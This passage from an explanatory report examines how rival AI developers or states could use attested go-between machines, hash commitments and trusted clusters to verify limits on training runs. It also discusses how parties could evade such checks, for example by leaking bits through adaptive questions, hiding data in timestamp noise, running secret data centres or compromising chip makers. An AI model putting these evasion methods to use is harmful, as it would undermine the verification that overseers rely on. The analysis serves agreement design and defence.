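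Baker and colleagues also describe a trusted cluster, in which the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers in a room that the owner of the records controls. The owner blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and checks that only the agreed amount of information comes out. The two developers could set up two such clusters, keeping each side's records in its own building on computers the other had supplied. No machine would then hold both sets of records, and the developers would not need to agree on a chip maker. But each developer would have to protect its computers inside a rival's building.

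Updates also need both developers' signatures, so each can veto them. A developer with something to hide could reject every security fix until the machine was too unsafe to use. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. The developers could similarly agree that blocking a fix for more than, say, 30 days counts as a breach unless an arbitrator accepts the objection.

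### How much the answers reveal

A "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit, and usually much less. If both sides think there is a 1 per cent chance of a "yes", the average answer carries:

−(0.01 × log2 0.01) − (0.99 × log2 0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

If the machine can also fail to answer, it has three possible outcomes, which can carry up to log2 3, or about 1.6 bits.

Letting the parties choose their own questions is much more dangerous. A developer could ask whether its rival's largest run used more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations, then halve the remaining range with each new question. Twenty answers would shrink the range to about a millionth of its original size. A hundred freely chosen questions could leak 100 bits. The developers should write the question into the agreement, limit how often they can ask it, and require both developers' signatures for any new question.

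### Records that never reach the machine

The go-between can judge only the records it receives, and a developer that broke the limit would want to withhold the records of that run. Most of the proposals for states address this with cryptographic commitments. During a run, equipment in the developer's data centre hashes the data and gives the hash to the other side. The developer can keep the data secret, but any records it later gives the go-between must match the hash.

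The equipment itself then needs to be trustworthy. Harack and colleagues suggest installing two or more devices of independent design that hash the same network traffic, with only the data centre's owner keeping a readable copy. If the hashes differ, both sides know something is wrong. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. A developer might still hide data in places that look like noise, such as the last digits of timestamps.

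No such equipment would record a run in a data centre that the other side didn't know about. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. A limit on very large runs is easier to police than a ban on research, because large runs need many chips. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find secret projects. An attested go-between would depend on these sources for evidence that its input was complete.

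### What changes when the users are rivals

Apple's phones protect a user partly by hiding them among millions of others. When a go-between has only two clients, it is always clear whose records it is reading, so privacy relays and anonymous tokens would be useless, and an attacker would not have to search for the right target.

Paid auditors and independent researchers, rather than ordinary users, found the faults in PCC and WhatsApp's service, so having few users to notice a fault matters less than it seems. Two developers with a great deal at stake could pay for more auditing and independent research.

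The bigger change is in who might attack. Baker and colleagues say that typical security research can trust at least one of the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user. Under a treaty, a government might direct all of them against the other side, for example by ordering a chip maker to hand over its signing keys or add a hidden weakness to its chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, or the two sides could jointly make simpler chips in older factories, though these chips would be too slow to run a large model well.

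Fear of being caught helps to keep Apple and Meta honest, but it may not restrain a state that has decided to abandon a treaty. As a substitute, Harack and colleagues suggest that each state place some of its valuable AI chips in neutral data centres, where it would risk losing them if it left the agreement.

A wrong verdict can also do more damage than a leak. In the previous section's example, a model that passed 1,000 tests could still have an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. If that were its rate of false alarms, the chance of at least one in five years of quarterly checks would be:

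1 − 0.997²⁰ ≈ 6 per cent

With a rate of 1 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent. A false "yes" might end the agreement, so someone has to review any "yes". Harack and colleagues would let human assessors see selected data and report one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. Afterwards, the assessors might be barred from working for any state or leading AI company for some years or, in extreme cases, have to live in isolation for years.

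Four features of the consumer services could be adapted:

| Feature | Where it exists | What rivals would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | Apple, Meta and Google | Each side keeps its own copy and signs every entry |
| Published software images | Signal and Apple | Both sides finish their review before the machine runs the image |
| Independent roots of trust | Signal's third recovery system, and Apple's service in Google's data centres | At least one chip maker that each side trusts |
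| Rewards for finding flaws | Apple | Both sides pay, and an outsider judges the reports |

The third feature has a serious limit. Every extra chip that runs the go-between holds another copy of the records, a trade-off Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge. If the two developers used an American chip and a Chinese chip, either government might be able to read all the records.

The services offer no precedent for the other things these proposals require. Their users have never had to approve an update jointly, guard the building alongside an adversary, or prove that they handed over all their data. No service has had to give a verdict that its users could not check and that might lead them to act against each other.

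### How secure the hardware has to be

Supporters can reasonably reply that the alternatives are also poor. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that both sides can inspect code down to the last byte, while a human inspector may remember whatever they see. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has set a small precedent outside the consumer services. In a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the participants inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack says they could apply the method at scale now. However, the participants were cooperating, so the demonstration is better evidence that the procedure works than that it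 would survive an attack.

Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but says it would be unwise to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also doubts that today's AI chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state. It adds that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so some important properties may be impossible to verify even on a perfectly secure machine.

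The go-between would need only a few machines, so the two developers could afford to guard them closely, take apart spare chips from the same batch and replace all the machines after a new attack. By contrast, Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips with more secure ones, as a more ambitious scheme might require, could cost $120 billion.

The two developers' records don't fit neatly into Harack's division between commercial data and state secrets. They belong to companies, but a rival government would want to steal a leading AI developer's training methods. The developers could limit what could be stolen from the go-between by sending it only the parts of their records needed to count operations and keeping the rest of their code and data themselves. The model would then have less evidence for judging whether four runs were really one.
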